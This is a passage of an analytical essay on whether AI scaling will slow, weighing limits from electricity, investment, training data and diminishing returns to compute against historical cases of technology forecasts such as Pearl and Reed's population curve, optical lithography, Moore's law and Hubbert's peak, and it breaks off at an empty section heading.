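Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. The 2024 study projected that the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute but only about 200 times as much power, or about 6 GW, because chips would be more efficient, calculations less precise and training runs longer. Later estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest run.

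The largest data center on Epoch AI's list in spring 2026 drew about 1.1 GW. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the computing power of the largest site doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100 equivalents to about 760,000. Building plans suggest slower growth after that. In June, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling every ten months. Some companies may have plans that Epoch AI doesn't know about, but a site this large is difficult to hide and takes years to build.

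Developers can avoid the limits of a single site by training one model at several. The 2024 study calculated that if an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop connected data centres across the US, the distance would add a tenth of a second to each update to the model. That still allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a training run hundreds of times larger than the trend requires. The study estimated that a developer could secure about 8 GW of power this way.

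The world's total electricity supply is a harder constraint. AI chips worldwide needed over 10 GW in January 2026. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 28% more efficient each year, demand nearly doubles annually and reaches about 145 GW in January 2030. If half of this demand is in the US, as Epoch AI assumes, the US would have to add about 18 GW for AI in 2028, 35 GW in 2029 and almost 70 GW in 2030. The US built gas power stations fastest between 2000 and 2010, when it added about 25 GW a year. On these assumptions, electricity starts to limit growth in about 2029. If the trend continued anyway, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates by late 2034.

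Electricity is fairly cheap compared with chips, so the main problem is how long it takes to supply. According to the 2024 study's forecast, powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if AI developers had to pay for every power station. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years. But connecting a new plant to the grid in the US takes about five years, building new transmission lines takes about ten, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Developers avoid some of these delays by building beside an existing power station or generating electricity on site. But gas plants need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, thought might be an obstacle.

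### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. That would be nearly 3% of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year now and will be perhaps $140 trillion by then. In 2033 they would spend $39 trillion, close to the world's total investment.

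This trend therefore has to slow within about seven years, and probably well before that. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calculated that spending by these four firms and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. They can do this for years, but the trend then depends on lenders and investors continuing to expect AI to be profitable.

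Spending $4 trillion would also run into the limit on electricity. The 1.1 GW site cost about $35 billion, and at that price $4 trillion would buy about 125 GW of data centres in a single year. According to the 2024 study, going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

Investors are unlikely to commit such sums all at once. Epoch AI argues in its article on lead times that they will fund one stage, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each stage takes longer than the last. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build a large data centre and two to three if the data centre requires its own large power station. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar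 cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times delays the projected date to about 2035.

That slowdown hasn't appeared in spending yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic's was close to $10 billion in the third quarter. The argument may still be right, since it applies most strongly to sums these companies haven't reached yet. But xAI built the first stage of its Colossus site in 122 days, so some lead times are much shorter when a company hurries.

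OpenAI argues that spending on compute pays for itself, because more compute produces better models, and the revenue from those models buys more compute. Its compute and revenue have both roughly tripled each year. Toby Ord doubts that compute drives revenue so directly, and thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If he's right, a year of disappointing sales would slow the growth in compute long before the world's supply of money became the limit.

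### Training data

In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what is counted.

Training compute is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers usually increase both together. Using all the web's text would mean about 30 times as much data and a model 30 times as large, or 900 times as much compute. The largest such run would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, 160 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit in late 2028 or early 2029. *Slowdown After 2028*, discussed below, also forecasts that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade.

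This date is less certain than it looks. Developers can train on the same text several times, although the model learns less each time. They can also add pictures and video, which Epoch AI thought might each contribute about as much as text. But they discard most of what they collect because its quality is poor, and copyright may keep them from using some of the best material.

Developers can also have AI write the training data. The 2024 study estimated that a model reasoning step by step uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and that its answers are as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute. A developer could then train the larger model on these answers. Writing them would take about as much compute as the training, so the total compute needed would double. With compute growing fourfold a year, this would delay the model by only six months. The researchers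 called this very speculative, because nobody had shown it working for the main training of a leading model. Models trained too heavily on AI-written text can also get worse.

AI-written data is most useful where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking and needs little human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in programming and mathematics, but it could matter more for abilities that are harder to check, such as the strategy and persuasion in Carlsmith's argument.

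### What more compute buys

Even if developers get all the compute they want, they need ever larger amounts for the same improvement. This follows from scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's error to the compute, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) used to train it. The error is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. In the best-known measurements, which OpenAI published in 2020,

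error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

so multiplying compute by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The effect accumulates slowly:

| Compute | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Starting amount | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 10,000 times | 63% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining error, but takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the error takes between eight and nine years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that developers had already halved it once by using a million times as much compute. A training run that halved it again, using a million times as much compute as Grok 4, would exceed every limit in the 2024 study, including latency.

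But a small drop in error can make a large practical difference. GPT-4 took several thousand times as much compute as GPT-2, which by this formula removes only about a third of the error. Yet GPT-2 could barely keep a paragraph on topic, while GPT-4 passed professional exams. Returns to compute still diminish when progress is measured by time horizon, but far less severely. A 2025 study by Whitfill and colleagues, covered below, estimated that the time horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.45, so developers need about 4.6 times as much training compute to double it if algorithms stay the same.

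### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a public question-and-answer session, Ord argues that developers are running out of affordable ways to use more compute. They are running short of good text for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and each gain there requires an enormous increase in compute. Reinforcement learning improved models cheaply at first because developers had used so little of it. Ord thought they could increase its use about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Each further tenfold increase would then raise the total cost of training nearly tenfold.

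Developers can also spend more on inference, which means running the finished model. Letting it work longer on each problem improves its answers, but the extra computing costs money every time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's chart shows the length of tasks AI can do but not what the work costs.

He forecasts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expects compute's contribution to AI progress since 2020 to fall by about half, though he accepts that a new method could restore it. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms have the effect of a further threefold increase. If the contribution from compute halves, a time horizon that was doubling every four months will double about every five and a half, which is a real slowdown but far from a plateau.

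Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high costs don't last. In April 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December a newer one needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that the smaller models behind these savings are more brittle, and that benchmarks probably overstate their abilities.

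It also questions Ord's figures for reinforcement learning. He compared two OpenAI charts and concluded that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods could change the result considerably. In one study of smaller models, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute.

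Ord's forecast is about the best models, and falling prices for last year's best capability don't guarantee that next year's best model will be better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers more direct evidence against him. It recalculated METR's trend while capping what the AI could spend on each task at a fraction of the cost of paying a person. Even with a cap of one thirty-second of that cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. Rising spending on inference therefore can't explain most of the recent trend. This doesn't refute Ord's other argument, that training will become too expensive to expand, which will get its first real test in 2027.

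### How the time horizon would respond

If compute grows more slowly, developers can run fewer experiments, so algorithms may improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models each grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. Given that pattern, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

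To check part of this, the researchers compared small and large models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028, the model projected a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off at the top is real, the delays are much longer, with a one-week time horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

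The starting trend in these forecasts, a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, is already out of date because recent models have improved faster. But the faster progress may come partly from faster growth in compute. In the researchers' data, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. If Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and compute gets 1.4 times cheaper, its compute grows 5.6-fold, which in this model means a doubling about every five months. METR's measurements since 2024 show a doubling roughly every three to four months. Compute could therefore account for much of the acceleration, in which case a shortage of it would slow progress sharply.

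The model's most doubtful assumption is that researchers hardly matter, whether they are people or AIs. With human labour added to the model, halving the growth in compute cuts growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. By design, the model leaves out the possibility that AI automates research and keeps improving without more chips. METR takes a milder view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expecting limits on compute to slow the trend "somewhat" and more work on algorithms to make up for part of the slowdown. METR also expected AI to automate a good deal of research once time horizons reached tens of hours, roughly where they are now.

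### Slower growth or none

A few of these limits are fixed. The web holds only so much human-written text, companies can't spend more than the world invests, and developers won't train a model for much longer than a year. Once developers reach one of these limits, that input can't add to further growth. Most of the other limits are on how fast people can build. Power stations, packaging plants and chip factories limit how much compute manufacturers can add each year, but the total keeps growing.

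If spending stopped growing, companies would still buy better chips each year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a strong case that AI progress could nevertheless slow. It calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. The version on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) predicts that this growth will become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Computing power would then grow about 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chips get cheaper, and progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. If AI hasn't reached the crucial thresholds before the slowdown, it might need decades to do so.

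*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the same forum, is more optimistic. In its calculation, hardware still improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold if investment stays at a constant share of the economy, so effective compute grows tenfold about every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at today's rate even if compute for experiments stops growing rapidly, which contradicts Whitfill and colleagues' model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded in an earlier report that greater efficiency was unlikely to fully offset slower growth in compute.

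Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to a working year takes seven doublings. On the optimistic assumption about algorithms, a four-month doubling time becomes seven months when spending levels off, and the seven doublings take about four years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the doubling time is about two years if compute grows 1.4-fold a year, so the seven doublings take about fourteen years. For growth to stop altogether, chips and algorithms would also have to stop improving.

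## Past predictions that a technology would level off

Experts have predicted limits to growth in many other fields, often on evidence that looked at least as strong as today's estimates for chips and electricity. Some of those limits were far too low, while in other cases growth stopped long before the people extrapolating it expected.

### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They didn't know that Verhulst had published the same curve eighty years earlier. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints their reasoning. Growth slows, they argued, as the "still unutilized potentialities of population support" in a limited area run out. In the form they settled on soon afterwards, the equation is

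population = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.03133t))

with the population in millions and t in years since 1780. The ceiling is about 197 million, and the inflection point falls in 1914.

Twenty years later, in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the curve with three new censuses. It was within 2% of the count in 1920 and 1930 but 3.7% too high in 1940. They couldn't tell whether the 1940 gap was temporary, so they fitted a second curve to all the data up to 1940, which lowered the population ceiling to 184 million. The later counts here come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

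| Year | Curve fitted to 1910 (millions) | Curve fitted to 1940 (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | in the fit | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | in the fit | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The second curve fitted the past better, with a typical error of 0.9 million people instead of 1.4 million, but it predicted the 1950 population less accurately. Both curves failed badly after that because of the baby boom and later immigration. By 2000 the population was 43% above the original ceiling.

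Pearl and Reed had no independent estimate of how many people the country could support, so they took their ceiling from the fitted curve. In 1910, the year of the last census they used, the population was 47% of that ceiling, and the curve's inflection point came four years later. This is the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in early logistic fits. The curve forecast the population well for forty years, but that was not evidence that the ceiling was right. Texas A&M's logistic fit to data up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

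Pearl and Reed said their law would hold only without a "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances". By 1940 the relevant circumstances included economic and social ones, which makes the forecast hard to refute but also much less useful, since a population forecast should allow for things like a baby boom. Pearl later estimated a limit of 2 billion for the world's population, which had passed it by 1930, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*.

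Forecasters can make the same mistake about a decline. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling at the same pace.

### The end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, called a resist, on a slice of silicon. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces how the industry's experts kept predicting that this process, optical lithography, was nearly finished. They had much better grounds than Pearl and Reed, because they started from the physics of light:

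smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The depth of focus is how far the silicon can be out of position before the image blurs. Experts in the late 1970s took k₁, which depends on the lens and the resist, to be about 1, and k₂ to be 0.5.

Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that this ratio is 0.5/NA, so NA couldn't exceed about 0.167. Experts also doubted that light with a wavelength much below 240 nanometres would be practical. With these numbers, the first equation gives a smallest possible feature of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

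The equations were correct, and they still are. The numbers that people put into them changed:

| Assumptions, at a wavelength of 240 nanometres | Smallest feature |
|---|---|
| NA = 0.167, k₁ = 1 | 1.44 microns |
| NA = 0.5, k₁ = 1 | 0.48 microns |
| NA = 0.5, k₁ = 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to raise their NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon then entered the business and built lenses that experts had thought impossible five years earlier. Chipmakers also learned to hold the silicon so precisely that they could accept a depth of focus no larger than the smallest feature, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better resists and process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories.

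The trade press kept announcing successors to optical lithography, with headlines such as "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir" in 1982. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, the X-ray effort depended mostly on a false belief that light could not print features below 0.25 microns. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* explains that an electron beam, another rival to optical lithography, draws a circuit one point at a time, so it takes longer as the number of transistors grows. Looking back on these programmes, Fabian Pease concluded that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

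When Henderson was writing, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again. Engineers went on to use 193-nanometre light, put water between the lens and the silicon, and exposed the same layer several times. The replacement, extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, was not used in mass production until around 2019, some thirty years late. The machines that use it cost more than $120 million each, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*.

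Henderson thinks the experts went wrong because years of gradual improvement had stopped them noticing their assumptions about lenses and customers. They then mistook the current state of lenses and customers for a law of nature.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook that governments use to plan energy policy. In 2018, the world was adding about 100 GW of solar capacity a year. The outlook's main scenario that year had annual additions falling to about 90 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added more than 600 GW in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

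The 2018 outlook was typical. For years, the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the IEA's scenarios against actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that they would stay roughly at that level. Annual additions peak at the inflection point of an S-curve of total capacity, so the agency was placing that point at about the present each time, much as a logistic fit made too early does.

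In the IEA's partial defence, these scenarios explore the results of governments' existing and announced policies and are not meant as forecasts. They also missed a feedback in which producing more panels made them cheaper, which increased demand. Commercial forecasters, whose figures were meant as forecasts, made similar mistakes. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that installations would top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but they reached about 135 GW in 2020. However, a study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarises, found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

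The agency's 2025 outlook again forecasts roughly flat solar additions, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This forecast is more likely to be right than its earlier ones. Solar provides just under a tenth of the world's electricity, and its output grew by more than a quarter in 2025. At that rate it would match the world's present electricity consumption in about ten years, so the growth rate has to fall soon unless people start using far more electricity. A forecaster can work this out from electricity demand, without fitting a curve to the number of panels.

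### The many ends of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. He projected another decade of doubling, a thousandfold increase to about 64,000 components by 1975, though he didn't expect the projection to be very precise. In 1975 he lowered the rate to one doubling every two years, and exponential growth continued for another half century.

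People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, often for good physical reasons. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs found that the silicon dioxide layer that insulates part of a transistor must be at least 0.7 nanometres thick, about four atoms, and that 1.2 nanometres was the practical minimum with existing methods. Under the industry's plans, the layer had to be thinner than one nanometre by 2012. They were right about silicon dioxide, and chipmakers got stuck at around 1.2 nanometres. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which works at a greater thickness.

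Other announcements were about cost. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* argues that Moore's law had barely held since chipmakers first had to expose a layer twice. It also reports that the lithographer Chris Mack led a long toast to the end of Moore's law at an industry conference.

The transistor count kept growing. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 104 billion, which works out to one doubling every 2.1 years. But the silicon also grew from 12 to about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. The people who announced the end of Moore's law were wrong about the total, though part of the growth came from using larger pieces of silicon,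 a source that has now run out.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. In 1994 Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz, and in November 2004 its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), 38 times as fast. The semiconductor industry's official 2001 roadmap projected that clock speeds would keep rising, to about 11.5 GHz in 2010 and nearly 29 GHz in 2016. But the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached only about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

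The roadmap relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974. A transistor's power consumption is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 times the original, its capacitance also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and it can switch 1/0.7 times as fast. Switching power is proportional to the product of these three, so each transistor uses 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip can run 43% faster without getting hotter.

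In the early 2000s this stopped working. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and running a chip faster made it hotter. Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, had warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, a chip would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. His warning was more useful than the straight line in the roadmap because he had identified heat as the quantity that was about to become unmanageable.

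Clock speeds had been doubling roughly every two years, but from late 2002 to late 2004 they rose by only a quarter. Anyone expecting them to level off gradually, as in a logistic curve, would have had little warning.

Computing as a whole kept growing. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip, and graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once, became the standard hardware for AI. But software that has to work one step at a time gained speed much more slowly than before. According to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, the speed of a single processor rose by about 50% a year until 2003, but by less than 5% a year by the late 2010s.

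### The fastest aircraft

In 1945 the official airspeed record was 975 km/h. By 1965 it was 3,332 km/h, a doubling about every eleven years. On that trend, aircraft would have reached the speed of an orbiting satellite around 2000. But the record has risen only once since 1965, to 3,530 km/h, which an American SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the earlier growth in aircraft speed came from three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and then turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop another.

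Faster flight was still physically possible, but it became very expensive. In 1967 a pilot flew the rocket-powered X-15 at over 7,200 km/h, although the flight didn't count for the record because a bomber had carried the plane into the air. Drag rises steeply with speed, and at three times the speed of sound the air heats an aircraft so much that the SR-71 had to be made mostly of titanium. Missiles and satellites had meanwhile taken over much of the military work that would have justified a faster plane.

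American officials in the 1960s expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but passengers turned out not to need the speed. Congress stopped funding the American model in 1971, and airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which burned a great deal of fuel and were too loud to cross most land at full speed. Today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

### A thousand reactors

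In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. The forecast seemed plausible at the time because American electricity use had been doubling every decade, and utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 alone.

The forecast assumed that two trends would continue, and neither did. If electricity use had kept growing at 7% a year, it would have risen about sixfold between 1973 and 2000. It only doubled, because the oil crises made energy expensive and people and businesses used it more carefully. Slower growth in electricity use therefore explains a factor of three in a forecast that was nearly ten times too high. The remaining factor of three came from nuclear power itself. Reactors took longer to build and cost far more than planned, interest rates rose, and regulators added requirements,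 especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders, including all those placed between 1974 and 1978.

France built enough reactors in the same period to supply about three-quarters of its electricity, so neither uranium supply nor engineering limited the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The Commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, which may have made its forecasters less cautious.

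### Hubbert's peak

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert predicted when American oil production would peak. He assumed that the total extracted to date would follow an S-curve, so that annual production would rise and fall symmetrically and peak when half the oil was gone. Unlike Pearl and Reed, he took the curve's ceiling from independent estimates by geologists, who expected the country (without Alaska) to yield 150 to 200 billion barrels in all. The lower figure put the peak around 1965 and the higher one around 1970.

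US oil production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Hubbert's prediction of this peak is probably the most famous success of any S-curve forecast. He didn't need a very accurate estimate of the total oil to get close to the date, since raising the estimate by a third delayed the predicted peak by only five years.

Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale by cracking the rock. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's ceiling was an estimate of the oil that companies could extract with the methods and at the prices he could foresee, and there was much more oil in the ground.

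Hubbert's forecast for world oil production was less accurate than his forecast for the United States. He expected world production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced more than twice that in 2000, and production has grown since. People who cite Hubbert as proof that the method works usually mention only the American peak.

### Do technologies follow S-curves?

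Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, did the most to popularise the S-curve among managers, through his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort invested in it, not against time. Early effort achieves little, then progress speeds up, and finally each improvement takes more effort as the technology nears its limit. He advised companies to work out the limit from physics and move to a new technology before reaching it. Sailing ships were one of his examples, because a sail can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion.

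Henderson's chart of lithography closely resembles one of Foster's curves, but she objects that the shape is easier to see in hindsight than to use for forecasting. An old technology can also improve suddenly once it has a rival. She cites research by Utterback and Kim on iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, which all got much better when electric or diesel competitors appeared. The improved gas lamps nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

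Clayton Christensen looked for S-curves in disk drives. As Henderson summarises his findings, individual components often improved well past the point where companies expected them to stop. A company that expected a technology to reach a limit moved its engineers to a different one. The old technology then stopped improving at that company, which seemed to confirm the expectation. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers beat established companies by putting components together in new ways, rather than by using better components. The small drives that displaced large ones held less data at first, so they would have looked like failures on a chart of capacity.

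Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test of the S-curve. Their 2004 working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, covered 23 technologies, and their 2005 article in the *Journal of Marketing* covered 14, in lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. Most didn't follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for years, jumped, and went flat again. Some rival technologies also overtook each other more than once, and others never did, whereas the standard theory predicts that the new one overtakes the old one exactly once.

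These irregular steps complicate both sides of the argument about AI. If a technology often pauses before another jump, two flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling, and a company that gives up during a pause may miss the next improvement. Such a technology also has no stable doubling time to extrapolate. METR's chart has been much smoother, perhaps because it combines many separate improvements in chips, data and training methods.

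### What separated good calls from bad ones

The forecasters who did best knew something about the limit that they couldn't have learned from the growth curve. Hubbert had estimates of the oil and Gelsinger knew how much heat a chip can shed, while Pearl and Reed had only the curve. But outside knowledge wasn't enough for the lithographers, who had the right equations and still set the limit about seven times higher than their successors did fifteen years later. It helps to ask which number in the calculation would have to change for growth to continue, and whether anyone is trying to change it. In lithography, the numbers depended on the lens, the resist and the required depth of focus, and whole companies were working on all three.

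A limit on one technique may not limit the technology as a whole. Silicon dioxide, clock speed and conventional oil wells all reached roughly the limits that experts had calculated, but people found other ways to get more transistors, computing and oil. Doing so can take a long time, as American oil production took 48 years to pass its old record. The limit on solar power is different because it comes from demand for electricity, so a better panel won't remove it.

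Some of the shortages that AI developers face mainly limit one technique, as the shortage of human-written text limits pretraining. A shortage of electricity would affect almost any method, though more efficient chips or algorithms would ease it.

Finally, someone has to pay for the successor technology. Chipmakers financed decades of work on extreme ultraviolet light because they could sell the smaller transistors. Nobody had a comparable reason to pay for faster airliners, and American utilities lost their reason to buy reactors. In both cases growth stopped far below any physical limit, so nobody could have predicted the stop from physics. Airliners and reactors are stronger precedents for sceptics about AI than their usual appeals to physical limits or the shape of the curve. If customers decide that existing AI systems are good enough, funding for better ones could run out while much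 improvement is still possible.

These cases don't show how often plateaus arrive when predicted. They are famous because a confident prediction memorably failed or, in Hubbert's case, succeeded. Astral Codex Ten collected its examples of premature plateaus to make fun of the S-curve objection, and a sceptic could make an equally long list of predicted advances that have not arrived, such as flying cars, moon bases and fusion power. Correct but dull forecasts, such as one that refrigerator sales will slow once every household has a refrigerator, rarely appear on either list. To estimate how often trends break, researchers need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

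## How long trends last when their cause is not understood

The nearest thing to such a sample is a database of costs that Béla Nagy and others compiled at the Santa Fe Institute. They included every technology, from transistors to beer, for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Technologies that companies abandoned early don't have ten years of figures, so the database over-represents successes, but nobody chose the technologies to make a point about plateaus.

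### Extrapolating the costs of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the 62 technologies in the database. They fitted each formula to a technology's costs up to a past date, forecast the costs for every later year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

The simplest formula is a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, the cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it, which is a warning to anyone who prefers an S-curve because it fits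 METR's data better. For the other five formulas, errors grew with distance at about the same rate:

√|log₁₀(forecast / actual cost)| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

By this equation, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, 2.8 after twenty and about 100 after fifty. No record in the database was longer than 39 years, so the fifty-year figure is an extrapolation.

Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production of nearly everything in the database grew exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt), and cost is proportional to x^(−w), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt) and falls by a fixed percentage each year. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) also found that the two laws did about equally well for 51 products, even though their test gave Wright's law the true figures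 for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

AI has the same ambiguity, because time and compute have both advanced steadily and a forecaster can't easily tell which of them the time horizon follows. If it follows compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the trend will slow when growth in compute does. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially to settle the question for costs, though they suspected that Moore's law would do worse over long periods. The good record of trend extrapolation therefore comes mostly from periods when production was growing steadily, and sceptics expect AI's inputs to stop growing steadily.

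### How far a forecast can drift

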